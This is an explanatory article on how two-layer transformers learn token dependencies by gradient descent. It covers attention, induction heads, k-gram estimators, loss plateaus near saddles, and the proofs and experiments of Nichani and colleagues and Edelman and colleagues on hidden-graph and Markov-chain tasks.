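# How transformers learn which tokens depend on which: plateaus and transitions in gradient training

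## Transformers, Markov sequences and what a plateau is

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and gives, at each position, a probability for every symbol that could come next. It is the standard architecture for large language models. Engineers train it by gradient descent. They measure its prediction error, calculate how a small change to each of its adjustable numbers (its weights) would affect that error, and change all the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many thousands of times.

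When researchers train small transformers on artificial sequences generated by a rule they chose, the prediction error often stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly. The flat stretch before the drop is called a plateau. During a plateau, the network predicts about as well as a cruder method that uses only part of the rule. For example, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers that first guessed uniformly, then predicted from how often each symbol had occurred, and only then from which symbol tends to follow which.

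### How attention moves information

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in artificial tasks, letters from a small alphabet. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position. The rest of the network operates on these vectors, one per position.

The attention head is the component that carries information from one position to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as at heart a weighted sum of vectors. For the current position, the head computes a score for that position and each earlier one. One learned matrix turns the current vector into a "query", a second turns each candidate vector into a "key", and the score is the dot product of the two, usually with a scaling factor. The softmax function then exponentiates each score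 and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. A third learned matrix turns each candidate vector into a "value", and the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights. Later positions get no weight, since otherwise the network could look up the token it is meant to predict.

If three positions have scores 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79 percent of the weight and the others just under 11 percent each. If the top score is 10 instead, the first position gets nearly all the weight, so the head copies it. If all the scores are equal, the head takes a plain average, as it does at the start of training, when its parameters are near zero. To "attend" to a position just means to give it a large weight.

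In an ordinary transformer, each head adds its output at each position to the vector there. The running total is called the residual stream, and second-layer heads compute their queries, keys and values from the stream after the first layer has updated it. If a first-layer head has copied the previous token's identity into every position, a second-layer head can score each position by the preceding token as well as the token at that position.

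Adding makes the network harder to analyse, because the contributions are summed into the same numbers and it is hard to know which part of the vector holds what. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, therefore gave each component its own part of the stream to write to. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, formalised this idea as the disentangled transformer, which appends each head's output to the stream instead of adding it. Each position starts with two codes, one for its token and one for its place in the sequence, and each code is a row of zeros with a single 1. With 10 possible tokens and 20 places, that makes 30 numbers. One head in the first layer appends 30 more, and one head in the second appends another 60, so the stream ends 120 numbers wide.

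The definition also merges the query and key matrices into a single attention matrix, folds the value matrix into the output and leaves out the feedforward layers (small networks, also called MLPs, that process each position separately). Theorists still use this model. For example, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses it with the same simplifications.

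Disentangled transformers are as expressive as ordinary attention-only transformers. Nichani and colleagues prove that for every transformer of either kind, there is one of the other kind with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every sequence. The disentangled version does, however, need a wider stream. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the disentangled stream as equivalent to a very wide ordinary one in which the different contributions hardly overlap.

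The theorem is about what the two networks can compute. It does not imply that gradient descent takes both along the same path, since they represent the same function with differently arranged weights, and it does not cover feedforward layers. It is somewhat reassuring that when Nichani and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with feedforward layers, its first-layer attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, still roughly reproduced the dependencies in the data.

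### A task with a hidden graph

The data in that experiment came from a task that Nichani and colleagues call random sequences with causal structure. It runs as follows.

1. Fix a graph for the whole of training. It gives each position at most one parent, an earlier position on which its token depends. Positions without a parent are roots.
2. For each new sequence, draw a fresh transition matrix. This is a table with one row per symbol, and the row for A holds the probabilities of each token whose parent is an A.
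3. Fill the positions from left to right. If a position has a parent, look up the parent's token and draw from that row. If it is a root, draw from the table's stationary distribution, the long-run frequencies of the symbols under that table.
4. Draw the last token uniformly from the alphabet, whatever came before.
5. Ask the network for the successor of the last token, which comes from the last token's row.

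In a small example with six tokens, position 1 is a root and the parent of positions 2 and 3. Position 2 is the parent of position 4, and position 3 is the parent of position 5. Position 6 holds the uniform draw, and the target depends only on that token. Only position 2 comes immediately after its parent, so the previous token is usually not the parent.

The weights can store the graph because it is the same in every sequence, but the table is new each time, so the network has to estimate it from the current sequence. This is in-context learning, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as learning that improves performance without gradient-based updates to the model's parameters. The uniform draw in step 4 makes every row of the table count equally in the score, so a network cannot do well by estimating only the rows for common symbols.

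Several familiar problems are special cases. If each position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Edelman and colleagues study this case, mostly with two or three symbols, and score the prediction at every position instead of only the last. If each even position has the odd position before it as its parent, the sequence is a list of input-output pairs, and the network must work out the function that links them. Allowing several parents per token also covers n-gram sequences, where each token depends on the previous n−1.

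Here, "causal" means that one token's value was used to generate another's. A statistical association between two tokens doesn't show which one generated the other, but in this task tokens can depend only on earlier ones, so the network only has to learn which earlier position matters. Nobody intervenes on the sequence by changing one token to see what happens to the rest, as the word would suggest in medicine or economics. In "causal attention", the word means only that a head cannot attend to later positions.

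### Predicting by counting

On its plateaus, a network resembles cruder methods that predict the next token by counting. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) defines a family of these methods, the k-gram estimators. A k-gram estimator takes the last k−1 tokens, finds every earlier place in the same sequence where they occur in that order, and counts which tokens came next. For k = 1 there is nothing to match, so the estimator counts every token in the sequence. On the sequence A B A C A B A, the estimators for k = 1, 2 and 3 give A, B and C, respectively, as the most likely next token.

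| Estimator | What it matches | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (unigram) | nothing | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| k = 2 (bigram) | the last token, A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| k = 3 (trigram) | the last two tokens, B A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A occurs four times. B, C and B follow the first three, and nothing follows the last one yet. The pair B A has occurred once before, and C came after it.

The best row depends on the rule that generated the data. If each token depends only on its predecessor, the trigram estimator discards two of its three useful observations. If each token depends on the previous two, the bigram estimator combines cases with different next-token probabilities, and more context does not fix this. Varre and colleagues call an estimator a sub-n-gram if its k is smaller than the n the data require. They also use the term for estimators that match only some of the relevant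 tokens, for example the token two places back but not the immediately preceding one.

Raw counts also give estimates that are too extreme in short sequences, such as the zeros in the table. For a Markov chain whose transition probabilities were drawn from a uniform prior, Edelman and colleagues correct this by adding one to each count before dividing. With a three-symbol alphabet, the corrected probabilities after A are 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A. The correction has less effect as the sequence grows.

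A two-layer transformer can count the pairs with a circuit called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described heads that complete the pattern A B … A with B. It presented direct evidence that these heads account for in-context learning in small attention-only models, and correlational evidence in larger models. In the Markov task, the circuit has to average over all earlier occurrences of the current token instead of copying from just one. Edelman and colleagues call this version a statistical induction head.

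In the sequence A B A C A B A, the first layer attends from each position to the previous one and appends a copy of the token there. Position 2 then holds "B, preceded by A", position 4 holds "C, preceded by A" and position 6 holds "B, preceded by A". The second layer compares the final token, A, with these appended copies and averages the tokens at the matching positions, 2, 4 and 6, which gives B 2/3 and C 1/3. (The first token has no predecessor and needs separate treatment, but its influence vanishes in long sequences.) For a general graph, the first layer attends to each position's parent instead of the previous position, and the second layer works the same way. Nichani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that gradient descent finds this solution.

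### Loss, gradient and flat stretches

Training a network to predict the next token usually means minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If C follows the sequence above, the loss is log 7 (about 1.95) for the unigram estimator, log 3 (about 1.10) for the bigram estimator, and zero for the trigram estimator. If B follows, the trigram estimator's loss is infinite, because it gave B a probability of zero. Nichani and colleagues avoid infinite losses in their analysis by adding a small constant to every predicted probability.

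The population loss is the average loss over all the transition matrices and sequences that the task can produce. Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, because the next token is random even to someone who knows the transition matrix exactly. A loss curve that flattens at this minimum can't improve further, so the plateaus of interest are the flat stretches above it.

Theorists usually study the population gradient, which is the gradient of the population loss. Real training runs use a stochastic gradient, which estimates the population gradient from a random batch of sequences. The difference between the two is the gradient noise. With freshly drawn sequences, the noise averages out to zero, and its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Going from the 128 sequences per batch in Varre and colleagues' experiments to the 1,024 in Nichani and colleagues'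 single-parent experiments would therefore reduce the noise by a factor of about 2.8 in the same model. Gradient flow is a further idealisation. It is the limit of ever smaller steps, in which the weights move continuously down the population gradient and the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of that gradient.

Under gradient flow, a flat loss curve means a small gradient. Where the gradient is exactly zero, the weights are at a stationary point. A stationary point is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The settings that matter most in this subject are only near-stationary. Varre and colleagues show that the gradient at their sub-n-gram solutions approaches zero as sequence length and weight magnitude go to infinity.

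A loss curve that flattens near a saddle can look almost the same as one that flattens near a minimum, as an example with just two weights, x and y, shows. The loss ½(x² − y²) has a saddle at the origin. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.000001, gradient flow shrinks x as e^(−t) and grows y as e^t. The loss drops from 0.5 to almost zero and is still only 0.0002 below zero at time 10, but by time 14 it has fallen by a further 0.7. Changing the minus sign to a plus turns the saddle into a minimum. Up to time 10, the two loss curves are almost impossible to tell apart on a plot, so anyone who stopped training there would have no reason to guess that one of them was about to fall.

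Saddles and local minima differ in curvature, the second derivatives of the loss, which a plot of loss against time does not show. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) notes that the plateaus around saddles can give a false impression of a local minimum. According to *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), the ratio of saddles to local minima in random functions of many variables grows exponentially with the number of variables. This suggests that saddles are the more likely cause of plateaus in large networks, but the loss of a transformer on a structured task is not a random function, so the argument cannot settle any particular case.

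The eventual drop in loss does not rule out that the plateau was at a local minimum. Gradient flow cannot leave a local minimum, but noise can push a training run out of a shallow one. Varre and colleagues attribute the escape from a sub-n-gram plateau to either the curvature of the loss landscape or stochastic noise.

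## How the gradient picks out the token that each token depends on

After training on the hidden-graph task, a disentangled transformer has a readable copy of the graph in its first layer. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers, with one attention head per layer, on sequences of 20 tokens from an alphabet of 10 symbols. They set every trained weight to zero, then ran gradient descent for 2^17 (131,072) steps. The learning rate started at 1 and decayed along a cosine curve, though the paper's appendix gives a rate of 0.3 for its single-parent experiments.

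Twenty tokens are few for estimating a table with ten rows, but the task was feasible because one or two symbols usually had most of the probability in each row. Each row came from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities, with its parameter set to 0.1. Under that prior, if A has appeared once and B followed it, B has a 55 percent chance of following A the next time.

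### What the trained weights hold

At this size the network has 5,700 weights. Almost all of them stayed small, but three blocks grew. In the first layer, a 20-by-20 block that scores positions against each other converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a positive entry in row i and column j if j is the parent of i, and zeros elsewhere. In the second layer, a 10-by-10 block compares the current token with the token that the first layer copied into each position. It converged to the identity matrix, so a position scores high when its copied token matches the current one. The third block, in the output matrix, also converged to an identity matrix. It passes on the average of the tokens that the second layer attends to.

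The same pattern appeared whether the graph was a list of input-output pairs, a Markov chain or a random graph. Nichani and colleagues also trained networks on 20 random graphs with three symbols. In these graphs, each position was a root with probability one half, and otherwise had a parent chosen at random from the earlier positions. The trained first layer gave the true parent 0.837 of its attention on average, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Uniform attention would give about 0.14. In the ordinary transformer with feedforward layers, the roots of the random graph seemed to attend to the first token in the sequence, although under the theory below they should spread their attention evenly.

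### The reduced model

A small example shows how weights with this pattern solve the task. Take the six-token graph from the previous section, in which position 1 is the parent of 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Let the sequence be A B B A C B. The first layer copies each parent's token to its child, so positions 2 and 3 receive an A, and positions 4 and 5 receive a B. The second layer compares the last token, B, with these copies, finds matches at positions 4 and 5, and averages the tokens there. The model therefore predicts A or C with probability one half each, which is how often each symbol followed a parent B in this sequence. If the first layer had copied the previous token instead, the second layer would have matched positions 3 and 4 and predicted B or A.

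Roots have no parent to copy, so they average all the tokens up to and including their own. Position 6 therefore receives a mixture that is half B, which gives it half the score of a full match. Attention to position 6 becomes negligible once the second layer multiplies its scores by a large enough number.

Nichani and colleagues call this solution Construction 1, and they build their proof around it. They fix every weight outside the three blocks at zero, fix the output block at the identity, and train only what is left:

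- A₁, a T-by-T matrix that holds the first layer's score for every pair of positions, where T is the sequence length;
- A₂, an S-by-S matrix that holds the second layer's score for every pair of symbols, where S is the size of the alphabet.

With 10 symbols and 20 positions, that leaves 310 trainable weights. If X is the matrix whose rows are the one-hot codes of the tokens, and x is the code of the last token, the whole reduced model is

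prediction = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(A₁) X A₂ᵀ x ).

The innermost term, softmax(A₁) X, gives the copied tokens. A₂ compares them with the last token, and the outer softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights. Multiplying by Xᵀ then averages the tokens with those weights.

The proof makes a large simplification by building in that the first layer looks only at positions and the second only at symbols. It does not show that gradient descent would discover this structure. The experiments suggest that gradient descent does, since all 5,700 weights were trained.

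The training procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, is also simplified. It starts A₁ at zero and A₂ at β₀ times the identity matrix, where β₀ is a small positive number. It trains A₁ alone for a set number of steps, then A₂ alone. Both stages use the population gradient.

### How the gradient scores a candidate parent

While β₀ is tiny, the second layer attends almost equally to every position, which makes the network a unigram estimator. The first layer affects the prediction only through a small correction proportional to β₀, so the gradient on A₁ comes entirely from that correction.

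The target comes from the last token's row of the table, so the last token and the target are a known parent and child. Suppose that row i of A₁ shifts a little weight towards position j. If the token at j is the same symbol as the last token, the copy at position i now resembles the last token more closely, so the second layer gives position i more weight and the predicted probability of the token at i goes up. This reduces the loss if the token at i is the same symbol as the target. Over many sequences, the gradient adds up how often both matches occur together, and a match on a rare target symbol counts for more than a match on a common one.

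Lemma 3 in the paper makes this exact. Write a for the token at position j and b for the token at position i. Let π(b | a) be the probability of b after a parent a in the current sequence's table, and μ(b) the long-run frequency of b under that table. The score of j as a candidate parent for i is

g(i, j) = E[ π(b | a) / μ(b) ] − 1,

where E is the average over tables and sequences. The ratio compares how likely b would be if a were its parent with how common b is anyway. If the two positions are unrelated, the ratio averages to 1 and the score is zero.

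The gradient with respect to row i is then

−(β₀ / ST) · J · (g + a small error).

Here g is the list of scores for row i, and the error shrinks as the sequence gets longer. J is the derivative of the softmax function. Multiplying by J turns the score of candidate j into p(j) × (g(i, j) − ḡ), where p(j) is the attention position i currently gives to j and ḡ is the attention-weighted average score. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a candidate gains if it scores above the average, and it gains faster the more attention it already has. All candidates start with equal attention. The one with the highest score gains fastest, and its lead grows until it has nearly all the attention and ḡ is close to its score.

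### Why the true parent scores highest

If j really is the parent of i, the pair (a, b) occurs with probability μ(a) π(b | a), and the score becomes

Σ μ(a) π(b | a)² / μ(b) − 1,

summed over all pairs of symbols and averaged over tables. This is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens. Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of two variables is from what it would be if they were independent. The usual version is built on logarithms. The chi-squared version divides the square of each joint probability by the product of the two separate probabilities, adds up the results and subtracts 1, and it is zero only if the variables are independent.

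For any other candidate j, the score combines the table, which describes parents and children, with the actual joint distribution of the tokens at i and j. The proof separates the two with the inequality xy ≤ ½x² + ½y², which shows that the score of j is at most half the mutual information between i and its parent plus half the mutual information between i and j. So the parent scores higher than j if it has more mutual information with i than j has.

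No earlier position carries more information about position i than i's parent does. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which W cannot carry more information about Z than Y does if W is related to Z only through Y. The inequality applies because each position has at most one parent and no earlier position can be a descendant of i, so every path in the graph from an earlier position to i runs through i's parent. In the six-token example, positions 4 and 5 are related only because both descend from position 1, and the path between them, 4–2–1–3–5, passes through position 3, the parent of 5.

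To make the parent's lead strict, Nichani and colleagues assume four things about the tables:

- no transition probability falls below γ/S, for some fixed γ > 0;
- the rows differ from the long-run frequencies by at least a set amount, so the parent makes a difference to the child;
- relabelling the symbols does not change the distribution of tables;
- the average table is uniform.

The parent's score then exceeds every other by at least γ³/(2S).

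The last assumption matters because a position can attend to itself in this model. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, since nothing carries more information about a token than the token itself. A position's score for itself is the sum of the table's diagonal entries minus 1, which averages to zero if the average table is uniform. If symbols tended to repeat in every sequence, the score would be positive and could be larger than the parent's score.

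The Chow–Liu algorithm of 1968 uses the same principle to recover trees from data. It calculates the mutual information between every pair of variables and keeps the tree with the largest total. The algorithm rests on maximum likelihood, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*. When the order of the variables is known, as it is in a sequence, the algorithm reduces to picking, for each position, the earlier position with the highest mutual information. If all the values are zero, the position is a root. Nichani and colleagues show that the first stage of training produces the same graph.

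The Chow–Liu version uses the mutual information given the table, so it requires the table behind each sequence. In place of the table, the network gets the target, a single draw from one of the table's rows, and averaging over many sequences makes up for the missing information.

### A worked example with two symbols

The scores are easy to calculate for a Markov chain with two symbols, 1 and 2. The calculation below applies the paper's formula for the score (its equation 22), though the paper itself does not work this case. The behaviour of such a chain depends mostly on one number,

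λ = π(1 | 1) + π(2 | 2) − 1,

which is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. If λ is positive, symbols tend to repeat. If it is negative, they tend to alternate. If it is zero, the next token does not depend on the current one at all.

In a two-symbol chain where each symbol repeats with probability 0.75, λ = 0.5 and both symbols have a long-run frequency of one half. The ratio π(b | a)/μ(b) is therefore 1.5 when a and b are the same and 0.5 when they differ. Neighbouring tokens are the same 75 percent of the time, so the average ratio for the parent is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25, and its score is 0.25. Tokens two apart are the same 62.5 percent of the time, which gives 0.625 × 1.5 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 1.125 and a score of 0.125. In general, the score for looking back k tokens is λ^(k+1), and the training gradient uses the average of this score over all the tables.

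If each row is uniformly random, π(1 | 1) and π(2 | 2) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so λ ranges from −1 to 1 with density 1 − |λ|. The average of λ^m is 2/((m+1)(m+2)) for even m and zero for odd m.

| Tokens back (k) | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = −0.5 | Average score, random rows | Average mutual information, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |
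| 1 (the parent) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/15 | 1/28 |
| 4 | 1/32 | −1/32 | 0 | 1/45 |

The score and the mutual information agree only for the parent. The token two places back carries information about the current one, but its score is positive in repeating chains and negative in alternating ones, so it averages to zero over all the tables. The parent's score is λ², which is never negative, so it doesn't cancel in the average. The token three places back therefore has the second-highest average score, and a first layer that has not finished learning should still have some attention at odd distances.

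The top row shows why the average table has to be uniform. If every sequence came from a chain with λ = 0.5, a position's score would be 1/2 for itself and 1/4 for its parent. Gradient descent on A₁ would then make each position attend to itself.

Uniformly random rows break the theorem's assumptions because they include probabilities and values of λ arbitrarily close to zero. Nichani and colleagues remark, however, that tables from a prior like this one satisfy their conditions with probability 0.99 for a suitable γ. The pattern of scores also holds without the extreme tables. If π(1 | 1) and π(2 | 2) are uniform between 0.05 and 0.95, every λ is multiplied by 0.9. The parent's score falls from 0.167 to 0.135, the score three places back falls from 0.067 to 0.044, and the scores that were zero stay zero. They also stay zero if we exclude chains with λ in a small symmetric interval around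 zero.

### A small second layer slows the first

The gradient on the first layer has a factor of β₀/(ST). If the second layer hardly distinguishes matching from non-matching positions, it makes little difference what the first layer copies, so the first layer learns slowly. If A₂ were zero, the first layer of the reduced model would get no gradient.

The proof needs β₀ to be small, at most a constant times T_eff^(−3/2), where T_eff is a measure of sequence length that equals T for a Markov chain. With 10 symbols, 20 positions and the constant set to 1, β₀ is about 0.011 and the whole factor about 0.00006. For the first stage, the paper gives a sufficient number of steps of order

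T² log T / (η₁ β₀),

where η₁ is the learning rate. One factor of T arises because each position contributes only about 1/T of the second layer's output. The other arises because the first layer starts with its attention spread over up to T candidates, and a candidate's gain is proportional to the attention it has. The logarithm is the lead that the parent's score needs in order to beat T competitors in a softmax.

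The loss stays nearly flat while the first layer learns the entire graph. One of the paper's bounds implies that, whatever A₁ is, every predicted probability stays within e^β₀ − 1 (about 0.011 in the example) of the symbol's frequency in the sequence, so the network still predicts much as a unigram estimator would. The plateau's length is partly an artefact of Algorithm 1, which holds the second layer at β₀ until the first has finished training. How long the plateau lasts when both layers train together is a separate problem.

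The loss falls in the second stage. By symmetry, the gradient changes A₂ only by raising β, the score for matching symbols minus the score for different ones. A position whose copied token matches the last token gets e^β times the attention of a position whose copied token doesn't. Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient on β is close to another kind of mutual information, and so β keeps growing until it is of order log T_eff. As β grows, the prediction moves from the symbol frequencies to the frequencies after the right parent.

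### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 puts the two stages together. It requires T_eff to be larger than some polynomial in 1/γ and S, and at least a fixed fraction of positions to have parents. Then there are learning rates and step counts with which Algorithm 1 achieves two things:

- every position that has a parent gives it at least 1 − O(1/T) of its first-layer attention;
- the loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times log T / T_eff^(cγ), where c is a positive constant that does not depend on γ or S.

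The effective sequence length, T_eff, is roughly the number of independent observations in a sequence. The graph consists of one or more separate trees, and T_eff is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree. A Markov chain has a single leaf, so T_eff = T. A list of input-output pairs also has T_eff = T, since each pair is a tree with one leaf. The six-token graph has a tree with two leaves, so its effective length is 3.

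In a star, where one root is the parent of almost every other position, T_eff is about 1 however long the sequence is, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. This is expected, because all the children in a star are drawn from the same row of the table, the row for the root's token. If the last token is a different symbol, the sequence contains no examples of what follows it, and no predictor could do well.

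The bound shrinks very slowly as sequences get longer. The proof gives an exponent of γ/24, where γ is always less than 1, so ignoring logarithms, halving the bound takes a sequence at least 2^24 (about 17 million) times as long. The theorem therefore shows that the excess loss goes to zero as sequences grow, but it can't be used to estimate the loss at any realistic length. The experiments worked with 20 tokens and 10 symbols, far outside the range where the bound is useful.

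Theorem 2 extends the result to tables unlike those seen in training. If a sequence is generated with the same graph from any table whose entries are all at least γ/S, then with probability at least 0.99, every predicted probability satisfies a similar bound, falling within log T / T_eff^(cγ) of the true one. The result extends to these tables because the weights hold only the graph and a rule for comparing symbols. It would not extend to a new graph, because the old one is fixed in A₁.

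### What the proof leaves out

Unlike ordinary training, Algorithm 1 has no gradient noise, trains one layer at a time, and fixes most of the weights at the values they should end up with. Its plateau ends because it switches to the second layer at a step chosen in advance, so the proof does not analyse how stochastic training leaves a plateau.

The paper's experiments use random batches and train all the weights at once, but they cannot fill this gap. No figure in the main text or the appendix plots the loss during training. The figures show the weights and attention patterns of trained networks, which are good evidence of what the networks end up learning but no evidence of how they change during training. The evidence for long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss comes from other experiments, such as those of Edelman and colleagues.

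An appendix sketches how the proof would change with a finite number of sequences. The sampling error in the scores shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of sequences, and the parent still has the highest score once the error is well below the gap between the parent and the runner-up. According to the sketch, on the order of T_eff log T sequences are enough for both stages. The second stage needs a different argument because sampling noise breaks the symmetry that kept A₂ simple, so Nichani and colleagues take a single large step on a fresh set of sequences. The sketch covers how much data the method needs, but not training in which every step brings a new random batch and a new error.

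### Later proofs

Later papers have relaxed some of these conditions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that gradient descent finds an induction head for Markov chains in a different simplified two-layer transformer, which encodes the distance between two positions instead of giving each position its own code. The paper describes its result as similar to that of Nichani and colleagues. The result suggests that the finding does not depend on the disentangled architecture, though the new proof covers only Markov chains.

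Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, drop the requirement that the last token be drawn uniformly. Their transformer has several heads in the first layer and a feedforward network with normalisation, and their tokens can have several parents. However, their analysis covers a narrower family of graphs, since the parents must sit at the same distances from every token. When each token has one parent, it gives the same theory as Nichani and colleagues'. Their first layer also lets each position attend only to earlier ones, so a token cannot outscore its own parent.

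The proof by Chen and colleagues is otherwise idealised in the same way. They analyse gradient flow on the population loss, train the feedforward network, the first attention layer and the second attention layer in turn, and start the second attention layer close to zero. They say they split the training into stages mainly to make the analysis easier, and they report similar convergence in experiments that trained everything at once.

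Cheng and colleagues allow the most general graphs, in which any position can have several parents at any distance. They prove that a single attention layer recovers the whole graph in polynomial time. Their training objective directly rewards each head for attending to positions with high values of a modified mutual information, which they estimate beforehand, rather than for predicting tokens. The result shows that softmax attention can learn such graphs by gradient ascent when it is given the right scores, but it is not evidence that next-token prediction provides those scores.

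Their bound on training time grows as T² log T and is inversely proportional to the gap between the best candidate's score and the runner-up's. In experiments on repeated copies of a ten-node graph, the number of steps to convergence followed both relations closely. The first-stage bound of Nichani and colleagues also contains the factor T² log T, but the bound here has no factor of 1/β₀ because the model has no second layer to slow training.

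## The stages of training on Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues plotted the loss throughout training for the simplest hidden graph, the Markov chain. The loss fell quickly at first, hardly changed for most of the run, and then fell quickly again.

Their transformers had two attention layers with one head each, no feedforward layers, and vectors of only 16 numbers. The attention scores used relative positions, so the first layer could learn to look one token back as a single rule for the whole sequence, instead of learning it separately for each position. Each training sequence had 100 tokens and came from a new chain with two or three symbols, with each row of its transition matrix drawn uniformly at random. Training used the predictions at every position, but the plots show only those at the last position.

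The experiments used batches of 64 sequences and the AdamW optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately. The plots cover about 125,000 sequences, or about 1,950 batches. With three symbols, the second drop came at around 92,000 sequences. The appendix gives a learning rate of 0.00003. AdamW rarely changes a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so 1,950 steps would move each weight by about 0.06 at most. That seems too little to turn uniform attention into sharp attention, so one of the reported numbers may be a misprint.

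Ten runs with different random seeds all had the same two drops, at slightly different times. Adding feedforward layers made the curves noisier but did not remove the stages.

### What the network predicts on the plateau

Edelman and colleagues compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution p and a prediction q, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over all symbols. This is the average extra loss from predicting q when the tokens follow p, and it is zero only if q equals p. When the reference is the true row of the transition matrix, the KL divergence is the test loss minus the part that no predictor can avoid.

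The paper shows its losses only as curves, but for two symbols they are easy to calculate from the uniform prior. In long sequences, the average divergence from the true row is about 0.21 for a uniform guess, 0.08 for the unigram estimator and zero for the bigram estimator, using natural logarithms. With only 100 tokens, the divergence is about 0.01 higher for both estimators.

A network whose loss plateaus at the unigram estimator's level may not be counting single tokens. In a chain where each of two symbols repeats with probability 0.75, the unigram estimator gives a repeat a probability of 0.5, which puts its loss 0.13 above the minimum. A predictor that uses the previous symbol but is overconfident, giving a repeat a probability of 0.92, has the same loss. Measuring the divergence from the unigram prediction distinguishes the two, since it is zero for the first and 0.61 for the second.

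Edelman and colleagues therefore also measured how far the network's predictions diverged from each strategy's, using the strategy's prediction as the reference. At the start, the network matched the uniform guess. Its divergence from the unigram strategy then dropped close to zero and stayed low throughout the plateau. At the second drop in the loss, this divergence rose while the divergence from the bigram strategy fell. So on the plateau, the network agreed with the unigram strategy in its predictions as well as its average loss.

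The attention patterns changed at the same time. Attention started out uniform, and by the end both layers had the pattern of the statistical induction head.

With eight symbols, the unigram stage was hard to see in sequences of 100 tokens, because the long-run frequencies of a random chain approach uniform as the number of symbols grows. Edelman and colleagues needed sequences of 200 tokens to see it, but the loss plateaued before the final drop at both lengths. A network can therefore train for a long time without using pair counts, even when predictions from single-token counts are hardly better than guessing.

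### One layer, three heads and one head

A transformer with a single layer never made the last transition. Edelman and colleagues trained it on about a million sequences, eight times as many as they used for the two-layer networks (ten times, according to the main text), and its loss stayed at the unigram level. Adding feedforward layers did not help, nor did switching between relative and absolute position encodings.

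On trigram data, where each token depends on the previous two, a network with three heads in each layer went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Each sequence had 200 tokens drawn from three symbols, and the learning rate was a thousand times higher than the one given for Markov chains.

With one head per layer, the network did no better than the bigram estimator. The first version of the paper and the blog post by Edelman and colleagues presented this as the final result of training such networks. The published version corrects this in a footnote, citing later work by Rajaraman and colleagues that found one head per layer can be enough if training lasts long enough. The original runs had probably stopped on a plateau. *What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves that two layers can represent the counting estimator for Markov chains of any order, so the poor result was not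 due to a lack of layers.

The sequence of stages varies somewhat with the setup. Varre and colleagues trained transformers on trigram data with five symbols and 32 tokens per sequence, and the first plateau they describe is already the bigram one. At that plateau, both first-layer heads attended to the previous token, although the task also required the token before it.

### Does the simpler solution delay the better one?

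Edelman and colleagues argue that counting single tokens hinders, rather than helps, learning to count pairs. They base this on two experiments in which they changed the training data and measured the loss on the original distribution.

The experiment in the first version of the paper used a family of two-symbol chains with a parameter p between 0 and 1. Let a be the probability that symbol 1 follows symbol 1, and b the probability that symbol 1 follows symbol 2. To generate a chain, the experiment draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, sets μ = x + p(1 − 2x), and draws y uniformly within 0.2 of μ, cutting it off at 0 and 1. It then assigns x and y to a and b in random order.

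At p = 0 the two rows of the transition matrix are nearly the same, so the current token hardly matters and the unigram estimator is close to optimal. At p = 1 the rows are nearly mirror images, so both symbols are about equally common and single-token counts are almost useless. Transformers trained near p = 1 learned faster and had no long plateau.

However, p also changes how much the current token reveals about the next one. The second eigenvalue λ, which measured this dependence in the previous section, equals a − b here. Ignoring the cut-offs, the average of λ² is p²/3 + 0.013, so it rises from about 0.013 at p = 0 to about 0.35 at p = 1, compared with 0.17 under the original uniform prior. In the theory of Nichani and colleagues, this average is also the score that distinguishes the parent in the gradient, so learning should be faster at higher p even if the unigram solution did no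 harm. When the rows mirror each other exactly, each sequence also has only one unknown probability instead of two, which makes the table easier to estimate.

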